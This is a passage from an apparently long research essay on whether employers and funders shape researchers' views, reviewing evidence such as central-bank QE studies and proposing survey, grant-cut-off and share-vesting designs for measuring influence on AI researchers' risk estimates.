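Economists at central banks resemble lab employees more closely than doctors, judges or students do, because they publish research on whether their own employer's policies work. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks tried to revive their economies through quantitative easing, which involves creating money to buy bonds and so lowers long-term interest rates. *Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková, Kempf and Pástor, 2021) compared 54 papers on the policy's effects in the United States, Britain and the euro area.

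Central bankers reported larger effects on output and inflation than academics did, and described them in more positive language. All the papers by central bankers that estimated the effect on output found it statistically significant, compared with half of the academic papers.

So far this is the same kind of evidence Stelfox and colleagues had. Economists who think central banks can steer an economy may want to work at one, and a bank may prefer to hire them. Central-bank economists may also know more about the policy than outsiders do. But Fabo and colleagues looked at careers too, and found that central-bank researchers who reported larger effects on output later did better. In a separate survey, central banks reported that their managers were substantially involved in producing research.

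If researchers expected such rewards, they had a motive to prefer methods that gave larger effects, and that would be influence. But the career results could arise even if every researcher reported what she believed. Managers might promote researchers whose conclusions they agreed with, and the others might leave for universities. This would combine selection by the employer with selective exit. Even a manager with no preference between conclusions might promote people with large results because such results are easier to publish.

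Researchers also dispute the size of the gap. Weale and Wieladek (2022) found that some of the results stopped being statistically significant when they gave less weight to outlying estimates. Fabo and colleagues replied that most of these outliers came from influential papers in respectable journals, and that it would be odd to assess central-bank research without its best-known papers. That seems right if the aim is to describe what central banks published. But with only 54 papers, a few unusual ones can account for much of an average difference, and they might be unusual for reasons unrelated to who paid for them.

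It would help to know what the same economists found before they joined a central bank or after they left. It would also help to study a bank whose leaders disliked bond-buying, since ambitious researchers there would have an incentive to find small effects. In AI, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) proposes a similar before-and-after comparison for language-processing researchers who join industry, but only as future work.

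### Why the answers differ

Only Chinoy and Koenen, and Frey and Meier, come close to estimating how much of a gap comes from selection and how much from influence. Carey, Stuckatz and Ash and their colleagues removed as much of the effect of selection as they could and measured what was left, so their results don't show how large that effect was.

| Study | Exposure | Outcome | Selection | Influence |
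|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelfox and colleagues | Financial ties to drug makers | Position in print | Unknown | Unknown |
| Carey and colleagues | Drug-company payments | Prescriptions | Removed where constant, not measured | An increase in the months after payment |
| Chinoy and Koenen | A new workplace | Party registration | Enough to explain most of the gap | Small on average, and only among the uncommitted |
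| Stuckatz | Changes in the employer's donations | Employees' donations | Removed where constant, not measured | A modest shift |
| Ash and colleagues | An economics course | Rulings and sentences | Limited by first-come admission | Probably most of the change after the course |
| Frey and Meier | Years of studying economics | Small gifts to student funds | Explains the gap | None found |
| Fabo and colleagues | Employment at a central bank | Published estimates | Mixed with influence | Mixed with selection |

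Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Economic arguments bear directly on a judge's work, and the decisions that changed after the course ranged from competition law to criminal sentences. Economics degrees don't teach students to stop giving seven francs to a hardship fund. Prescribing one similar drug instead of another is a small change for a doctor, but for many Americans, party is part of their identity. Researchers who looked only at party registration would conclude that workplaces hardly influence people, while those who looked only at prescriptions would conclude that even a free meal can influence them.

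People also seem easier to influence when nobody can show that they are wrong. Doctors who had taken a company's money still switched to the generic when it was chemically the same and clearly cheaper. An economist estimating the effect of bond-buying has to compare the economy with one nobody can observe, in which the bond-buying never happened, and several defensible methods give different answers. An estimate of extinction risk is even harder to check. But the Zurich donations did not change, even though they had no correct answer either, so the lack of a checkable answer may allow influence without causing it.

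The length of exposure matters less than one might expect. The judges' course, which Naidu and Ash describe as two weeks of instruction, seems to have changed rulings for years, while several years of economics lectures did not change students' donations. The doctors responded within months to gifts that were often no more than a meal. Long exposure may still have effects that these designs miss. Carey and colleagues had three years of records, which is enough to see what follows a meal but not what follows twenty years of meals with the same company's representatives. A doctor with that history would have a 2013 baseline that already included the effects of earlier meals, and the fixed effect would remove them along with everything else that made her different from other doctors.

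## How a study of AI researchers could separate the explanations

A study should begin with doctoral students and people in their first research jobs, most of whom have never taken money from a lab or a safety funder, and keep asking them the same questions for years, whatever jobs they take. A study that begins with established AI researchers will miss any influence that has already happened.

### When to ask first

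The first survey has to reach people shortly before they apply for jobs or grants, because a change of mind can lead them to apply. Suppose a doctoral student puts the risk from AI at 5% in her first year. In her third year she reads a lot about AI safety and her estimate rises to 20%, which persuades her to apply to a safety nonprofit. Two years into that job, her estimate is still 20%. A study that surveyed her only in her first year and at the nonprofit would find a rise of 15 points and might wrongly attribute it to the job.

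Starting the surveys on her first day at work would avoid that mistake but would miss any change she made in the hope of being hired. The researchers need an early survey and several more before the move, perhaps one every six months. Each time, they should also ask where she hopes to work next and whether she has applied.

If a researcher's estimate of AI risk rose before she took any interest in safety jobs, that interest probably didn't cause the change. If it rose after she began hoping for a grant, the dates alone wouldn't be enough to tell whether she found the arguments convincing or was adapting to the funder.

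The invitation should go to every AI student in the chosen departments and describe a study of careers and opinions about technology, without mentioning extinction. The researchers should pay for each completed survey and write to personal email addresses, since people lose their work addresses when they leave a job. The study's own funding should come from a source such as a national research council, not from a lab or a safety funder.

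The study also has to follow people who leave. Someone who joins a lab, dislikes it and quits after four months should still count as a lab joiner in the main comparison, so that selective exit doesn't distort it. Following leavers also shows whether a view fades when the salary stops.

### What to ask

In each survey, respondents would estimate the risk from AI by a fixed date, such as 2100. They would also estimate how likely each of the same five labs would be to delay a model that its own tests had found dangerous. Analysts could then compare an employee's trust in her lab with her trust in it when she was a student, and with her trust in its rivals. Respondents would also answer a question about policy, with a fixed list of options from no new rules to a pause. Each person should get the same wording every time, since a new format can shift answers as much as a new job might.

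To compare what people believe with what they say publicly, the researchers would ask these questions twice, some weeks apart, once anonymously and once with the answers posted on a public website under the person's name. Half the panel, chosen at random, would get the named version first. If an employee expresses more trust in her lab after joining it, but only in her named answers, she is probably being careful about what she says in public. If her anonymous answers show the same rise, she probably believes what she says.

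Strict anonymity is impossible because the study team must link each person's answers over time. An outside body could hold the list that matches names to codes, so the team sees only codes. Even then, in a small field, a job title and a starting date might identify someone, and a nervous employee might give the safe answer.

For the most sensitive questions, the researchers could use *randomised response*, which protects participants even if their answers leak. Suppose a participant is asked whether her employer would knowingly release an unsafe model. She privately rolls a die, answers yes on a one, no on a six, and truthfully on any other number. Nobody can tell whether she said yes because of the roll, but the researchers can still estimate how many people in the group would truthfully say yes. If 40% say yes, they subtract the sixth who rolled a one, leaving 23.3%, and divide by the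 two thirds who answered truthfully. The true share is about 35%. This method needs more than twice as many people as a direct question for the same precision.

### Comparing movers with people who stayed

The main calculation is a subtraction:

Effect of the move = (average change among movers) − (average change among similar people who stayed)

For example, if the average risk estimate of students who join safety nonprofits rises from 14% to 19%, while that of similar people who stay in university research rises from 13% to 15%, the effect of joining is 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points. Both groups must answer in the same months. The baseline is the last survey before those who joined began to consider the job, and earlier surveys show whether the two groups' estimates were already diverging.

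"Similar" should mean similar in risk estimate, research subject, familiarity with the arguments about AI risk, and the jobs people hoped to get. The best comparison group is people who applied for the same jobs and didn't get them, or who turned down an offer for a practical reason, such as a partner's job in another city.

Matching people on their risk estimates can create a false effect. Answers vary from day to day, so a student who says 20% in one survey may usually say 12%. If most stayers are less worried than most movers, a stayer who answers 20% is more likely than a mover with the same answer to have been unusually gloomy that day, and her next answer will tend to be lower. If the matched stayers fall back to 16% while the movers remain at 20%, the formula gives an effect of 4 points even though nobody's view has changed. The researchers can avoid most of this error by matching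 people on one survey and measuring change from the next, with both surveys taken before the move.

The result would reflect the effect of the whole job, including colleagues and confidential information as well as pay. Isolating the effect of pay requires comparing people who do similar work but are paid differently, which is why shares are useful to study.

### How many people the panel needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on how much individuals' estimates change anyway (the standard deviation, s) and on the difference the researchers want to detect (d):

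n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means the study would detect a real difference of size d four times out of five.

If s is 15 points, a study needs about 154 people per group to detect a difference of 4.8 points, each employer's effect in the invented example where influence explained the whole gap. Halving the difference quadruples the required sample, so the study needs about 613 people per group to detect 2.4 points, the effect when influence explained only half the gap.

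The 15-point figure is an assumption. The nine-month changes that the Forecasting Research Institute measured can't replace it, because they don't convert into percentage points of risk. Detecting a difference of 4.8 points would take 69 people per group if the true figure is 10 points, and 273 per group if it is 20. Surveying a hundred students twice before the main study would give a better figure.

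People who stay are easier to find than people who move, so the study could recruit three stayers for every mover. It would then need 103 movers to detect 4.8 points and about 409 to detect 2.4. Asking each question twice at each date and averaging the answers would also reduce the number of people needed. If half the variance in people's changes came from careless answers, the original 154 would fall to about 115.

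These are still large numbers for a small field. The biggest group of AI safety people in the surveys described earlier was the 59 at the February 2026 meeting, all of whom had already joined the field. If 10% of the new panel take safety funding within four years and 70% of those keep answering, the researchers would have to enrol about 1,470 students to end up with 103 of these movers. At the 10% response rate of the latest AI Impacts survey, they would have to send about 14,700 invitations, roughly four fifths as many as AI Impacts sent in 2023. To detect 2.4 points, they would need nearly 60,000 invitations, though students might reply more readily than busy professionals.

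The panel could detect a large influence but would probably miss a small one, unless it ran for many years and combined several generations of students. A finding of no effect might also be misread. With 40 movers and 40 stayers, the margin of error is about 6.6 points either way, so a result of zero would be compatible with an effect of 4.8 points.

Comparing lab joiners directly with nonprofit joiners requires far fewer people, because the employers' effects add up if they push views in opposite directions. Detecting a total difference of 9.6 points would take 39 people in each group. But that comparison can't show which employer changed people's minds, so the study still needs the stayers.

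### Applicants just above and below a cut-off

The panel's first useful results would arrive around 2030. Some existing funding decisions have already divided similar people into paid and unpaid groups.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on AI safety and other long-term problems, scores applications from −5 to +5. One manager assesses each application, others may add scores, and the fund approves it if the average is above a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 to 2.5 for some time and then 2.9 in 2023. An applicant who scored 3.0 that year would have received a grant, and one who scored 2.8 would not. Both had chosen to apply and the managers rated them almost equally, so neither self-selection nor funder selection can explain much of any difference in their views two years later.

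The Long-Term Future Fund's managers clearly know which cases were close. *The grant decision boundary* describes disguised versions of grants that they narrowly accepted or rejected. The fund has also described promising applications that it turned down only because it lacked money. Those applicants would make a good comparison group, because they weren't rejected for their views. A researcher would need the fund's private scores and the applicants' consent.

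Few people score so close to the line. If one applicant in ten scored within 0.3 points of it, finding 154 on each side would take about 3,080 applications. The grants are also small, with a median of about $23,000, so they might not last long enough to change anyone's views. A rejected applicant may get money elsewhere, perhaps from the same donors, since Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the fund's money in 2022. She may also turn against the field out of disappointment, and the study would then mistake the effect of the refusal for an effect of the grant. Managers who like an applicant's opinions could also raise her score from 2.8 to 3.0.

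The results would also be weak evidence about larger grants. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, and explains that they also generate grants themselves, for example by headhunting founders. A founder recruited this way may never have faced a scored cut-off, and may have a closer relationship with her funder than someone who sent in a form.

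A funder could remove most of these problems by drawing lots. Suppose a fellowship with 50 places gives 30 to the strongest applicants and draws lots for the other 20 among 60 people it considers about equally good. That produces 20 winners and 40 losers a year, chosen only by chance, so nobody can change a score to affect who wins. With two losers for each winner, the study would need about 115 winners to detect 4.8 points, which six such fellowships could supply in a year. Disappointment would still affect the losers, but less if they knew they had lost a draw.

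### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund began giving away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in February 2022, and by August it had committed roughly $30 million to AI safety. Its grants included $1.5 million to a mathematician for alignment theory and $250,000 to AI Impacts for a survey of AI researchers. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund closed. Recipients lost money they had been promised, and some who had been paid in the previous three months faced demands to return what they had received.

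These recipients lost their funding for reasons unrelated to AI or their opinions. This is rare, since funders usually drop people whose work they no longer like, as the drug companies did with Winkle. If the money had been keeping recipients' risk estimates high, those estimates should have fallen compared with those of similar researchers whose Open Philanthropy grants continued.

But OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy, and many people changed their minds about AI that winter. Comparing the two groups removes this problem only if both reacted to ChatGPT in the same way. The fraud at FTX also embarrassed effective altruists, so recipients might have distanced themselves from the movement and its opinions out of shame. Other safety funders invited recipients who had lost funding to apply to them, so many may have gone without money for only a few weeks. Those who found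 no other funding may have been the least committed.

No grant from the fund had lasted even a year before the collapse, so there was little influence to undo. Nobody surveyed the recipients in October 2022, and asking them now what they believed then would mostly measure their memories. A study of the collapse would have to rely on what they wrote at the time.

### Shares and Anthropic's stock-market listing

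Lab employees' shares change in value and become easier to sell while the employees keep the same jobs and colleagues. These changes are the best opportunity to separate the effect of money on their views from the effect of the rest of the job.

*Vesting* is when promised shares become an employee's own. At Anthropic this first happens after six months, so the timing depends on when an employee was hired rather than on the news. Researchers could compare the views on AI risk of employees in their fifth month with those of employees in their seventh. However, employees expect their shares from the day they accept the job, so any influence may begin then. Employees who dislike the company may also leave before the six months are up, as Jacob Coxon did.

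In a *tender offer*, a company or its investors buy shares from staff at a set price, usually before the company is listed on a stock market. Employees who sell have less money to lose from bad news about the lab. But those who already doubt the lab are more likely to sell, so a comparison of sellers with holders couldn't show whether selling changed their views or their views led them to sell. If only staff with a minimum length of service may sell, researchers can compare everyone just above the minimum with everyone just below it, whether or not they sold.

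Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 affected far more people at once. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the shares sold at $83, opened at $111.50 and fell to about $95 by the afternoon. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares that day and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must schedule sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days after making the plan before they can sell. The seven founders must keep most of their shares for longer. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* says they can sell up to 29% from about May 2027 and the rest from about November.

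The prospectus set out the main restrictions before trading began, so later news about AI did not determine them. The waiting period also helps, because an employee who arranges in March to sell in May can't have been responding to April's news. Researchers could survey her when she makes the plan and again after the sale. This would compare the same person at two times, though she may stop thinking like a shareholder as soon as she has arranged to sell.

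A clean baseline is no longer possible, because Anthropic's employees had known for months before the listing that they were likely to become rich. But KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a survey this winter would still come before they can turn most of their wealth into cash.

The biggest problem is that share prices rise with the same news that changes risk estimates. Suppose a lab announces a far more capable model. Its shares rise by 20%, and researchers raise their risk estimates by 3 points whether or not they own shares. A study of shareholders alone would show them becoming richer and more worried at the same time, which could be mistaken for evidence that wealth causes worry. The news could also hide an effect of wealth. If the extra wealth lowered shareholders'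 estimates by 3 points, the two changes would cancel out and their estimates would appear unchanged.

The listing coincided with other news. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the American stock market fell about 2% that day, and that Coxon addressed a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. An employee who saw the protest might have changed her mind for reasons unrelated to her shares.

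Comparing staff who own many shares with colleagues who own few would control for the news, since both groups hear it. But the employees who own the most usually joined earliest, when the company was small and perhaps attracted more people worried about AI. A better comparison would be between people hired just before and just after a jump in the company's valuation. Anthropic was worth about $20 billion in 2024 and about $1.5 trillion at the listing. An engineer's award of $500,000 in shares at the 2024 valuation would have been worth about $37 million at the listing, ignoring dilution from new shares. The same award at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion would have been worth less than $800,000.

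Those two engineers joined two years apart, so they differ in other ways. People hired a month before and a month after a single funding round would be more alike. But there are fewer of them, and the company may have changed its offers to make up for the higher price.

Staff at other labs are also an imperfect comparison group. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, so a Google DeepMind employee with Google shares also gains a little when Anthropic does well.

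Charitable pledges complicate the idea of a financial interest. Anthropic adds up to three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee gives to charity, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the value of these gifts depends on the share price. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's finding that much of the money is likely to go to effective altruist and AI safety groups. An employee who has pledged nearly all her shares has little personal wealth at stake, but she may still want the price to stay high for the sake of her cause. The study should ask about pledges and record which safety grants originally came from lab shares.

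The listing seems better suited to testing trust in a company than belief in AI's importance. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes lab employees as deeply convinced of AI's singular importance before the windfall, so that conviction may have little room to grow.

A lab could run a much better test by adopting the proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash. It could switch a randomly chosen half of them in January and the other half a year later. During that year, the two groups would do the same work and hear the same news but have different financial stakes in the lab. One lab probably employs too few evaluators to detect a small effect, but several labs could combine their results.

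### Coding what people have already written

Old papers and posts are a cheaper substitute for the panel, and the only way to recover what people thought before November 2022. Researchers would collect each person's dated writing and remove names, employers, dates and acknowledgements. Two readers would then independently rate every passage for the danger it attributes to AI, the trust it expresses in companies and the policy it favours. They must not know who wrote it, because a reader who knows that an author has joined Google may read complacency into it. A language model could rate most of the passages if people checked a large sample of its ratings.

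The researchers would then apply the same subtraction to movers and stayers. They should ignore the first year after each move, since a paper published two months into a new job mostly reflects work done in the old one.

Some of the data for such a study already exists. Bosten and Kleinberg have released a dataset of 58,687 language-processing papers that classifies authors' affiliations as industry or non-industry. There should also be enough researchers who have moved between sectors. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, cite research finding that 25% of AI researchers at five leading institutions went on to industry.

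Working out who paid for a paper is harder. Bosten and Kleinberg found an industry author on 28% of their papers, while Gnewuch and Ruas, who searched acknowledgements for funders, found industry funding for only 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. The two studies cover different papers and years, but Gnewuch and Ruas attribute their lower figures partly to counting only direct funding, and they treat their count of funded papers as a lower bound. They also classed a funder as industry only if it was neither public nor nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy would be in the same category as the National Science Foundation. A study of safety funding would have to separate the two. Disclosure is also patchy. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the main language-processing association doesn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

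Researchers' publications record only their stated views. Most AI papers don't mention extinction, and an author's silence may mean that she is unconcerned, that her employer vetoed a paragraph, or that extinction is outside the paper's topic. Those running the study should treat silence as missing data, but then they will mostly be studying people who like to write about risk. A change of subject can also look like a change of opinion. Someone who used to write essays about the fate of humanity and now publishes test results for a lab may be as frightened as before.

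The panel could show how far to trust this method. If its members let the study team code their posts, the team can compare the ratings with the members' anonymous answers. If the two rarely agree, studies of older writing will show what researchers published but not what they believed.

### What different results would mean

The panel, the cut-offs and the share events could produce many combinations of results. These are the most informative, along with some that would leave the question open:

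| Result | Best explanation | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Future movers differ from stayers before they consider the job, and both groups change equally afterwards | Self-selection, funder selection or both | Equal influence on both groups would look the same |
| Among people who apply for the same grant, winners were already more worried than losers | Funder selection | The winners may simply have written better applications |
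| The groups start alike, and movers' anonymous answers shift after they start work | Influence from the job | It may come from information or colleagues, not pay |
| That shift fades when people leave or sell their shares | Funding influence | Leavers and sellers may be unusual, or may have new employers who influence them |
| Named answers shift after a move, but anonymous answers don't | Pay affects stated views, not held views | People may not trust the promise of anonymity |
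| Nobody's answers change, but people who disagree with an employer leave | Selective exit | Some may have left before their views had time to change |
| Lab joiners' trust in their own lab rises, but their risk estimates don't change | Influence on trust only | They may have learned that the lab really is careful |
| Winners and losers of a funding lottery differ two years later | Influence from the grant | Losing the draw may have changed the losers |
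| Views shift after people start hoping for a job but before they apply | Open | Sincere persuasion and adapting to a funder have the same timing |
| Shareholders' risk estimates rise along with the share price | Open | The same news may have caused both |
| Movers and stayers don't differ, but the margin of error is 6 points | Open | The study is too small to rule out a large effect |
| Many movers stop answering, and few stayers do | Open | The missing people may be the ones who changed most |
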